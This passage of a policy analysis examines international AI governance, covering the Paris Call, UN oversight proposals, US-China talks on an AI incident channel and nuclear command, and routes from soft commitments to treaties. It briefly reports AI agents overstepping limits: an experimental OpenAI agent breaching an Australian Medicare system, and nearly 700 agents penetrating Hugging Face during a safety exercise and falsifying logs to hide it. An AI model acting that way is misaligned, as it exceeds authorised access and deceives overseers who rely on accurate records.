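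Much of the text covers concerns raised at Bletchley. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open-weight models, but made no specific promise to prevent it. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

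The commitments are weaker where they would give outsiders some control. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. Signatories see value in sharing information about serious incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. OpenAI signed the text, but if another of its agents entered a foreign government's system, the company would have no deadline under the text for reporting the breach and no designated body to report it to. The promised shutdown mechanism is more relevant to such a case, because the Medicare agent was an experimental model under test, but it would help only if someone noticed what the agent was doing.

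The Call has no deadlines or common risk limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered it too weak. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué also gave no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the Call can be without the two countries that lead in AI.

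On 23 November Guterres made a much wider proposal, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A deadline would make discussion move faster than it does in the Dialogue. But within days the Second Committee divided over a much less demanding text. Countries could conceivably agree on a short political document by late 2027, but independent oversight of the largest developers is very unlikely by then without American support.

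### Small technical forums or universal ones

Supporters of small forums can argue that testing a frontier model requires scarce specialists, expensive computing and access to information that a company will not show to all 193 UN member governments. Details of how to defeat a model's safeguards could also help an attacker. A few institutes that trust one another can share such findings and repeat one another's tests. They can also respond faster than a yearly meeting of all UN members. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Security Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack is now under 24 hours.

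The record partly supports this view. Since 2024 the institutes have tested models and improved their methods together, while the UN has mostly been setting up its new bodies. But this comparison favours small forums because it is based on technical work. The small forums have achieved no more than the UN on binding rules, since no summit or network has yet set a common limit on what a company may build or release.

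They also leave out most of the people whom a failure could harm. A pathogen made with the help of a model would not stay in the countries that signed the Paris Call. Cuba told the Second Committee that developing countries need a real part in setting the rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Dialogue, which shows that an open invitation does not by itself make a forum inclusive. Wide membership does not guarantee wide agreement either, since fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the Russian text.

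Drift away from safety has been a serious weakness of the summits, but less so of the institutes. The Paris summit gave safety little attention, and two governments renamed their institutes that year, yet the joint exercises continued because permanent staff ran them. This suggests that governments should not leave technical work to an annual event whose host can change the subject. The UN panel has a similar advantage, since its mandate does not depend on the next host's interests.

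The hardest problem for the small forums is that companies decide how much to show them. A developer can stop cooperating, offer a test version that differs from the final product, or give the institutes too little time. Some companies have recently given evaluators much closer access, but the companies still negotiate the terms. Miliband described the companies' promise of transparency as an offer that they and governments should follow through on. A national or regional law can make transparency mandatory, and the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. Neither the summits nor the UN has such power.

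A few institutes can develop a test for dangerous biological knowledge and share the results without revealing the questions. A system for reporting incidents needs far more members, because nobody knows in advance whose computers an AI agent will enter. Australia belongs to the network of institutes, but OpenAI still had no agreed official to call.

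## Direct talks between the United States and China

A forum can do useful work without the strongest AI powers. The states that endorsed the latest REAIM text can apply it to their own armed forces, and a network of institutes can agree on how to test a model. But a forum without the United States and China cannot make rules for their nuclear forces, and it has little influence over the companies in those countries that build most of the leading models. Although neither country endorsed that REAIM text, the two have reached a few understandings with each other, including an early one on nuclear weapons.

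### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network a nuclear power uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders and send orders to its forces. Satellites and radars watch for launches, officers and computers interpret the signals, and a leader decides whether to respond. AI could help at each stage, for example by sorting sensor data, suggesting options or rerouting messages when part of the network fails.

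The main danger of using AI in nuclear early warning is a false alarm that people believe. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader may have only minutes to decide how to respond. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered it. An officer who trusted an AI system might not have questioned its warning. Designers would also have to train such a system on simulations, because no data exist from a real nuclear missile attack.

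Better software might also have recognised the sunlight and spared Petrov the decision. But a system that makes fewer mistakes can still be more dangerous if people stop checking it. Errors can also start outside the nuclear network. In September 2026, a chatbot's fabricated claim about Chinese nuclear cargo nearly led American forces to intercept a ship.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the two countries' new AI dialogue began, calls this their only concrete understanding on AI up to then.

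In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations, six nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote in favour.

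The United States thus accepted a principle from its main rival and then rejected a similar one at the UN. One likely reason is that the resolution goes further than the Lima statement. A president who launched missiles because of a false AI warning would still have met the Lima statement's requirement, because a human made the decision. The resolution also covers the warning system and the communications, which governments keep secret and may want to automate further. Unlike the Lima statement, it links human control to disarmament, describing it as a measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

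The bargain also differs between the two settings. In Lima, each president received the same promise he made, from a rival whose weapons could destroy his country. In the Assembly, most of the states making the demand have no nuclear weapons and give up nothing in return. They can also propose a stronger text the following year, as supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have done.

General hostility to the UN is a weaker explanation. It fits the United States, which voted against the resolution on military AI on the same day, but Britain and France did not oppose that resolution. All three countries had also promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so the wording or the link to disarmament probably mattered more to Britain and France. China has also been selective. It refused to endorse the REAIM text of September 2024, which called for human control over nuclear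 use, but agreed to the same idea with Biden two months later.

### The agreement of September 2026

The first official talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as specialised work on risk. The talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, which Asia Society attributes mainly to who staffed them.

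The second attempt grew out of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, held a first session on AI in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterward each government published its own list of results.

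The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The list announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese list, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), contains the same two points. The Chinese release adds that the two armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

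The lists differ on what to call the technology. In the American version, the leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump prefers, while the Chinese version kept the old term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is mostly branding, but it could cause trouble if officials ever have to decide whether a fault in an ordinary system counts as a "super intelligence" incident.

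Neither government promised to restrain its own development of AI. Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control (both quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump afterwards ruled out "putting on brakes" and said he did not want to open American AI up to China.

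### What followed in November

Bessent described larger ambitions in a speech in New York in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he also planned to focus on the subject in talks with China during the upcoming Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

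Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying that a person must be involved before any major military operation begins. The passage of the Chinese account quoted by Rediff (2026) is much more general and does not mention military action. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

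On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists its four points, which concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials before international courts, and nuclear war. None deals with AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

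The table separates what the governments put in writing from what officials said.

| Occasion | Content on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Written accounts by both governments |
| New York, November 2026 | Exchanges on testing and human judgment | Bessent's speech |
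| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A person involved in any major military operation | Bessent's interview |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI under human control | Xi's remarks, as Chinese state media reported them |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | None | Joint written text |

If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to all large military operations. But the wording is vague. People were "involved" in the Minab strike too, and a drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle might not count as a "major" action. No one has written the principle down, and that same week in Geneva, American diplomats were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

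It is unclear whether the promised November exchange between officials took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in advance, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still urging the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might loosely count as an exchange, but it did not settle how the incident channel would work. The firm results therefore remain the September agreements to talk and to set up the channel.

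### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The company has to notice the intrusion and give an American official enough detail to judge how serious it is. The official then has to reach someone in Beijing who can warn the hospital and who believes the intrusion was an accident. A direct line between the capitals would speed up only this last step.

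Companies have to report incidents to their own governments before a hotline between the two countries can help. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A hotline could not have helped Australia until OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. California has required the largest developers to report certain critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the state's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a break-in that did little damage. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, reports a California state senator's suggestion that the state could try out cooperation with China before the federal government did.

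The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. VOA describes one such case, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the Hugging Face platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as that from an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The lower threshold could produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them closely. The higher one would keep notices rare, but officials might have to wait for damage before sending a warning that could have prevented it. A sensible compromise would be to report intrusions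 into hospitals, power grids and military networks at once, whatever the damage, and to list other intrusions in a regular report.

The Chinese side has raised similar questions. 玉渊谭天, which spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, says the governments should define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It says they should also agree on how quickly each must report, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. The last point would be the hardest, because the other side would first have to discover that something had gone unreported.

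A channel also needs named contacts who are always on duty and understand the technology. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He can negotiate such arrangements but cannot staff the channel themselves. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

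Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides handle sensitive information. A full report might reveal secrets that companies and governments will want to protect, such as how an unreleased model works, which customers it serves or how someone could defeat its safeguards. The first message could be short, giving the time, the systems affected, whether the intrusion is continuing and whom to call. That would be enough to start repairs without disclosing the model's design.

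Even a well-designed channel would miss some cases. If criminals use an open-weight Chinese model in an attack, its developer and Beijing may both be unaware of it. A government that attacks deliberately will not report itself, and it could use the channel to pass off the attack as an accident. The recipient would need some evidence of its own before relying on the message.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

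Some commentators compare the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to install it in June 1963, after messages between them had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They chose written messages to reduce misunderstandings and give leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour. In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, so that Moscow would not misread their purpose.

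The hotline worked without a list of reportable incidents because leaders decided when to use it. An AI channel could include such a link for emergencies, but most communication would be more routine. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a closer model for routine communication. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals. Each navy reported incidents through naval attachés, and officers from both met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit fleet sizes or weapons, yet serious incidents became rarer and the meetings continued after relations worsened in the 1980s.

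An agreement on AI could likewise include rules of conduct and a procedure for warnings. For example, the two governments might promise to keep companies from testing autonomous agents on the open internet without someone watching them. The comparison with naval agreements is limited because navies obey governments, whereas AI companies are private. A captain also notices a collision immediately, while harm done by an AI agent may go unseen for weeks.

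The United States and China already have a similar channel for military encounters at sea. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports that their armed forces met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review a set of rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Such channels have a mixed record. China suspended these maritime talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China has therefore sometimes closed a channel in protest just when it was most needed. This record gives reason to doubt Triolo's view that a channel for AI incidents could remain useful during periods of tension.

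### Whether two powers are enough

The case for putting bilateral talks first is that they include the two countries most likely to cause or suffer a serious AI crisis. The United States refuses to let the UN govern AI, so talks with Beijing may be the only setting where it will discuss common procedures with its main competitor. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. A working channel would do more than another declaration with 90 signatories for the narrow task of preventing an accident from turning into a conflict between the two states.

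A US–China channel would do much less for other countries. It would not have warned Australia about the agent in its health portal, and it leaves out the other nuclear powers, whose warning systems could fail in the same way. The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’* reports that smaller countries worried about the three presidents making decisions that affected them. China says it does not see bilateral talks as a substitute for wider ones. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and supported a central role for the UN in the same statement.

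The talks limit nothing, as critics object, but they can still reduce danger, as the hotline and the 1972 agreement did without limiting any weapons. The objection becomes serious if governments present a warning procedure as a substitute for preventing incidents. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI would not affect competition. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department also helped write that month's restrictions on remote access to chips.

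The dialogue's greater weakness is its dependence on two leaders. It is part of the same negotiations as tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington will test the détente. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, is more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), he interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability last. Lasting stability would require permanent staff and a written procedure, neither of which the 2024 Geneva talks produced.

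A written procedure could also help countries outside the talks. From 1986 the Soviet Union signed agreements similar to its agreement with the United States on incidents at sea with Britain, West Germany, France and several other NATO members. Australia or Japan could ask Washington and Beijing for the same warnings the two governments give each other, but only if those governments publish what they have agreed.

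## Whether informal initiatives can lead to binding rules

The summit declarations, the company pledges and the understandings between Washington and Beijing are all political commitments. Some of their supporters hope they will become law. Informal work has led to binding rules before, on landmines, arms exports and nuclear material, but under conditions that AI only partly meets.

### Three scales of bindingness

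Diplomats usually divide agreements into binding treaties and non-binding declarations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, use three scales instead:

- Obligation: how far a rule legally binds a state.
- Precision: how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids.
- Delegation: how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rule.

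Agreements can vary independently in how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise but delegated very little authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of principles for relations between East and West, was fairly precise but explicitly not binding.

Whether a commitment is legally binding affects what other states can do about a breach. Under a treaty, an injured state can demand reparation, use any dispute procedure the parties have accepted, or suspend some of its own concessions. If the commitment is only a declaration, it can only complain and apply political pressure. But a binding treaty can require little. The UN's climate convention commits parties to act, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. Most arms control treaties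 let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Precision matters more in international law than in national law. A national court can clarify a vague standard such as "due care" over many cases, whereas governments mostly interpret vague international rules for themselves. A precise political commitment can therefore constrain a state more than a vague treaty. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and for more than 50 years the nuclear powers have been able to argue that they comply. The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines are not binding, but they set a strong presumption against selling missiles above a specified payload and range, so members can tell whether a sale goes against that presumption.

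A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine motorists who normally drive at 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 would change nothing. A precise standard for checking AI targets could likewise require less than careful armed forces already do.

The table applies the three scales to some of the instruments that bear on AI.

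| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Low | Low | Low |
| REAIM's A Coruña text | Low | Medium: specific steps with many qualifiers | Low |
| Missile Technology Control Regime guidelines | Low | High | Low |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | High, once in force | Low | Low: a conference of the parties, but no court |
| Landmine treaty | High | High | Low: mostly reports by the parties |
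| Chemical Weapons Convention | High | High | High: the OPCW inspects |

### Writing a treaty without the opponents

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the usual models for campaigners who want to move negotiations out of the CCW. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria wrote the first drafts. Delegations finished the text in Oslo in less than three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for its mines in Korea and stayed out when it did not get one. In Ottawa, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force 15 months later.

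Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006, the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and three months later Norway gathered willing governments in Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin.

Both campaigns targeted a clearly defined weapon. The mine treaty, for example, covers mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. Both weapons also carried a stigma because they went on killing farmers and children long after wars had ended. In each campaign, a lead state set a deadline and paid for meetings. Most of the founding states could also do without the weapons, partly because they defined them to suit themselves. The cluster munitions treaty exempts shells with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet can detect and attack a single target and meets certain other conditions.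 Several European armies wanted to keep such shells. The drafters thus treated a sensor that finds its own target as a safeguard, whereas in the debate on autonomous weapons it is the source of concern.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable object | Largely: the CCW's experts agreed on a definition in 2026 | Hardly: armies use similar software for many tasks | Partly: a threshold of computing power is possible but soon out of date |
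| Stigma | Some, but no well-known toll of victims | Some since the Minab strike | Fear of disasters, but more than a billion people use AI |
| Low military value to likely founders | No, and the value is rising | No | No, and the economic value is high |
| Committed lead state | Austria | The Netherlands and South Korea, but for voluntary principles | None comparable |

Autonomous weapons are the closest parallel to landmines and cluster munitions, but they have more military value, which is the factor that most affects which states join a treaty. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined the treaties banning those two earlier weapons. In November 2026, diplomats named Britain and Japan among the states resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, while France and Germany looked for a compromise. Austria could probably gather enough governments to write a treaty, but it would start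 with fewer major arms producers than Canada had for landmines or Norway had for cluster munitions.

Frontier AI is also a poor match for landmines because it has uses across the whole economy, while mines are a narrow class of military technology. Hatz notes that the same objection is often made to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. A government can destroy its stock of mines without affecting its hospitals or banks, but destroying its general-purpose models would affect both. A treaty on frontier AI would have to regulate particular practices, such as testing or releasing a model.

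### Adopting a blocked text by vote

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate by consensus and, if a few states block the result, take the finished text to the UN General Assembly. The Arms Trade Treaty came about this way. The first conference failed in July 2012, when the United States and others asked for more time. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020.

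This route worked because negotiators already had a complete treaty and only three states openly opposed it. The United States voted in favour. The talks on autonomous weapons have produced elements rather than treaty articles, and the opponents of binding rules include the United States and Russia. If the CCW's experts have a full draft by 2028 and only one or two states then reject it, the two cases will be much more alike.

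A text that fails at the last minute also contains concessions to the states that rejected it or later decline to join. The Arms Trade Treaty has weaker rules on ammunition than on weapons, largely because of American objections, but the United States never ratified it. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons would face the same problem if they took the CCW's text to the Assembly unchanged, since the group cut references to predictability and ethics to keep the support of Russia and the United States.

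Adoption does not guarantee that a treaty will take effect. In 1996 India blocked a ban on nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and 3 against. But the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, ratify it, so any one of them can still block it. Thirty years later it is not in force. Any treaty on AI that required ratification by the leading AI powers would have the same weakness, while one without such a requirement could take effect without binding them.

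### Summits that revive an existing treaty

Summits can also help agreed rules take effect, as the Nuclear Security Summits did between 2010 and 2016. A 1980 convention required states to protect civilian nuclear material during international transport. In 2005 its parties agreed on an amendment to cover material and facilities inside each country, but it could not take effect until two-thirds of them ratified it. By the time President Barack Obama invited 47 governments to Washington in April 2010, the amendment had only about a third of the ratifications it needed. At the four summits, leaders announced what their countries had done, including whether they had ratified the amendment. It took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

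The summits probably sped up ratification, although some states would have ratified anyway and the United States did so only in 2015. The leaders did not have to negotiate a new rule. They shared a fear of nuclear terrorism, had a lead state with great influence, and could easily count ratifications. Agreement was also easier because the convention leaves out military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock, so nuclear powers did not have to open their arsenals.

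The AI summits have mostly produced new declarations, but they could use this method. REAIM could ask its participants to join Additional Protocol I, which would oblige more states to review new weapons under Article 36. The obvious treaty for civilian AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which still lacks most of the ratifications it needs. Switzerland, the host of the AI summit planned for 2027, has signed but not ratified it. Even a few ratifications in Geneva would change the law, which none of the earlier AI summits did.

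### From guidelines to national law

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows that informal rules can become law without a treaty. Seven governments published its guidelines in 1987 and applied them through their own export laws. In 1990 the US Congress also required sanctions on foreign companies that traded in listed missile technology. An exporter can now go to prison for a sale that no treaty forbids. Even China, which is not a member, promised in the early 1990s to observe the guidelines after the United States had imposed sanctions on Chinese companies.

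This worked because the founders included the main Western suppliers of missile technology, their list was specific enough for customs officers to use, and each founder already had a licensing system. The military value of missiles was a smaller obstacle than that of landmines, since the guidelines restrict sales rather than the members' own missiles. The drawback is that each government also interprets the guidelines for itself. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to apply the looser rules for less sensitive items to many large, slow drones, which made them easier to sell.

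Some voluntary commitments on AI have already been followed by binding rules. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul were voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. The legislature could build on a practice that companies had already tried, although it was not implementing the Seoul text. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks.

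National law is thus the most promising route to binding rules for civilian AI, because the leading developers are in a few jurisdictions and a legislature can act without foreign consent. It is much less promising for military AI. A parliament can require its own army to test targeting software, but it has no authority over a rival's army, and a defence ministry does not need customs clearance to use its own weapons.

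### States that leave

Recent withdrawals suggest that even a strong treaty depends on military circumstances. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia and cited the threat it poses. UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* mentions Moscow's warning that it might take "military-technical measures" in response to Finland's decision. Ukraine tried to suspend the landmine treaty in July 2025. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends.

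The five governments that left the landmine treaty had given up mines when they thought they would not need them. They changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine, where minefields slowed both armies. An agreement on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, since the war has also made drones more valuable. Four of the five also declined to endorse REAIM's text in A Coruña, even though it was voluntary.

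The treaties have value despite the withdrawals. About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, including most of NATO. Those that left had to win votes in parliament, explain themselves in public and wait six months. Political commitments offer less protection. The United States suspended its work on the Political Declaration on military AI without a notice period and never had to announce a withdrawal.

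Delegation also depends on states' continued consent. UA.News reports that when Russia left the European convention against torture, the convention's committee lost its mandate to monitor places of detention there. Russia had already stopped cooperating, so the arrangement was no longer working when the mandate ended. An AI inspectorate could lose access in the same way if a power first stopped cooperating and then left the agreement.

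### A binding treaty on AI without defence

One binding treaty on AI exists, but it is not in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium.

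*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025) describes how negotiators wanted many signatories, so they settled for general principles that each government could carry out in its own way. The EU and the United States dominated the talks, and each insisted on a gap in coverage. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept obligations for public authorities and their contractors, but not for private companies in general. The European Commission wanted companies covered unless a state opted out, but gave way.

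The positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that countries such as China could not join while exempting their security services from its principles. EU governments had just excluded national security from their own AI Act and did not give the Commission a mandate to negotiate on it. The convention therefore exempts national security activities, on the understanding that they must still respect international law.

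Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) counts this as the first of three exemptions, alongside those for research and national defence. According to the European Commission (2025), defence is outside the convention in line with the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps the organisation out of military matters. The research exemption covers systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

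The duty on private companies is vague. A state must either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and Opinio Juris points out that neither the text nor the official explanation defines these measures. The first declarations differ widely. Norway will apply the principles to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine promises only other appropriate measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record.

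In late October 2026 that record listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, which ratified on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, to which the EU does not belong. A Council of Europe leaflet nonetheless describes "a global framework in place" and counts all G7 members among the signatories. France, Germany and Italy are included only because the EU signed for its member states.

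The delay is not unusual. The organisation's Budapest Convention on cybercrime had the same threshold and took 28 months to collect five ratifications, although it already had four at this stage. It now has about 80 parties. Fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed the AI convention, so ratification by Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and one other signatory would be enough.

According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), governments hesitate to ratify the convention partly because doing so can require a parliamentary vote and new laws. Ratification would also start a conference of the parties that could interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out, and some governments may fear that this will limit their freedom to regulate. The article uses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for a treaty that is binding in form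 but so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories gain a reputation for supporting rights without having to change much at home. They do accept one legal duty, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, not to defeat the object and purpose of a treaty they have signed.

Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about the main security risks. It would not cover the American targeting system used before the Minab strike, because it excludes defence. In the pathogen case, a developer's duties would depend on how its government chose to treat private companies under the convention. The Medicare breach involved an experimental model, so the research exemption might apply, and the United States has not ratified the convention in any case.

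The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* argues that UN efforts on AI may not produce a binding treaty either, and compares them to the nuclear weapons ban, which is aimed at states that refuse to join. The Council of Europe treaty's exclusion of defence is weak evidence for this, since it follows from the Council's Statute and shows little about what states would accept elsewhere. The treaty's exemption for national security is better evidence, because European governments that support strict rules on civilian AI insisted on it.

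### Stepping stone or substitute

Many lawyers and political scientists see soft commitments as preparation for law, because states can make them stricter once they know what works. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, but it shaped the binding covenant on civil and political rights that states adopted in 1966. A soft text can also get around a veto. Abbott and colleagues mention a European charter of social rights. A binding version needed unanimity, so every member of the European Community except Britain adopted the charter as a non-binding guide for later legislation.

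Critics reply that soft commitments can take the place of law. For instance, a company that has published a safety framework can argue that regulation is unnecessary. Hoxtell cites an OECD database of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, most of them non-binding. If voluntary texts led to law by themselves, there should be more AI treaties by now, although most of these policies are only a few years old.

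Which of these happens may depend on whether the major powers agree. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that soft and binding rules reinforce each other when powerful states want the same thing. When those states disagree, each side promotes texts that undermine the other's. For example, after the 2008 treaty banned cluster munitions, the United States supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many newer ones. About 50 states rejected it in 2011, partly because it would have given legal cover to weapons the treaty had banned.

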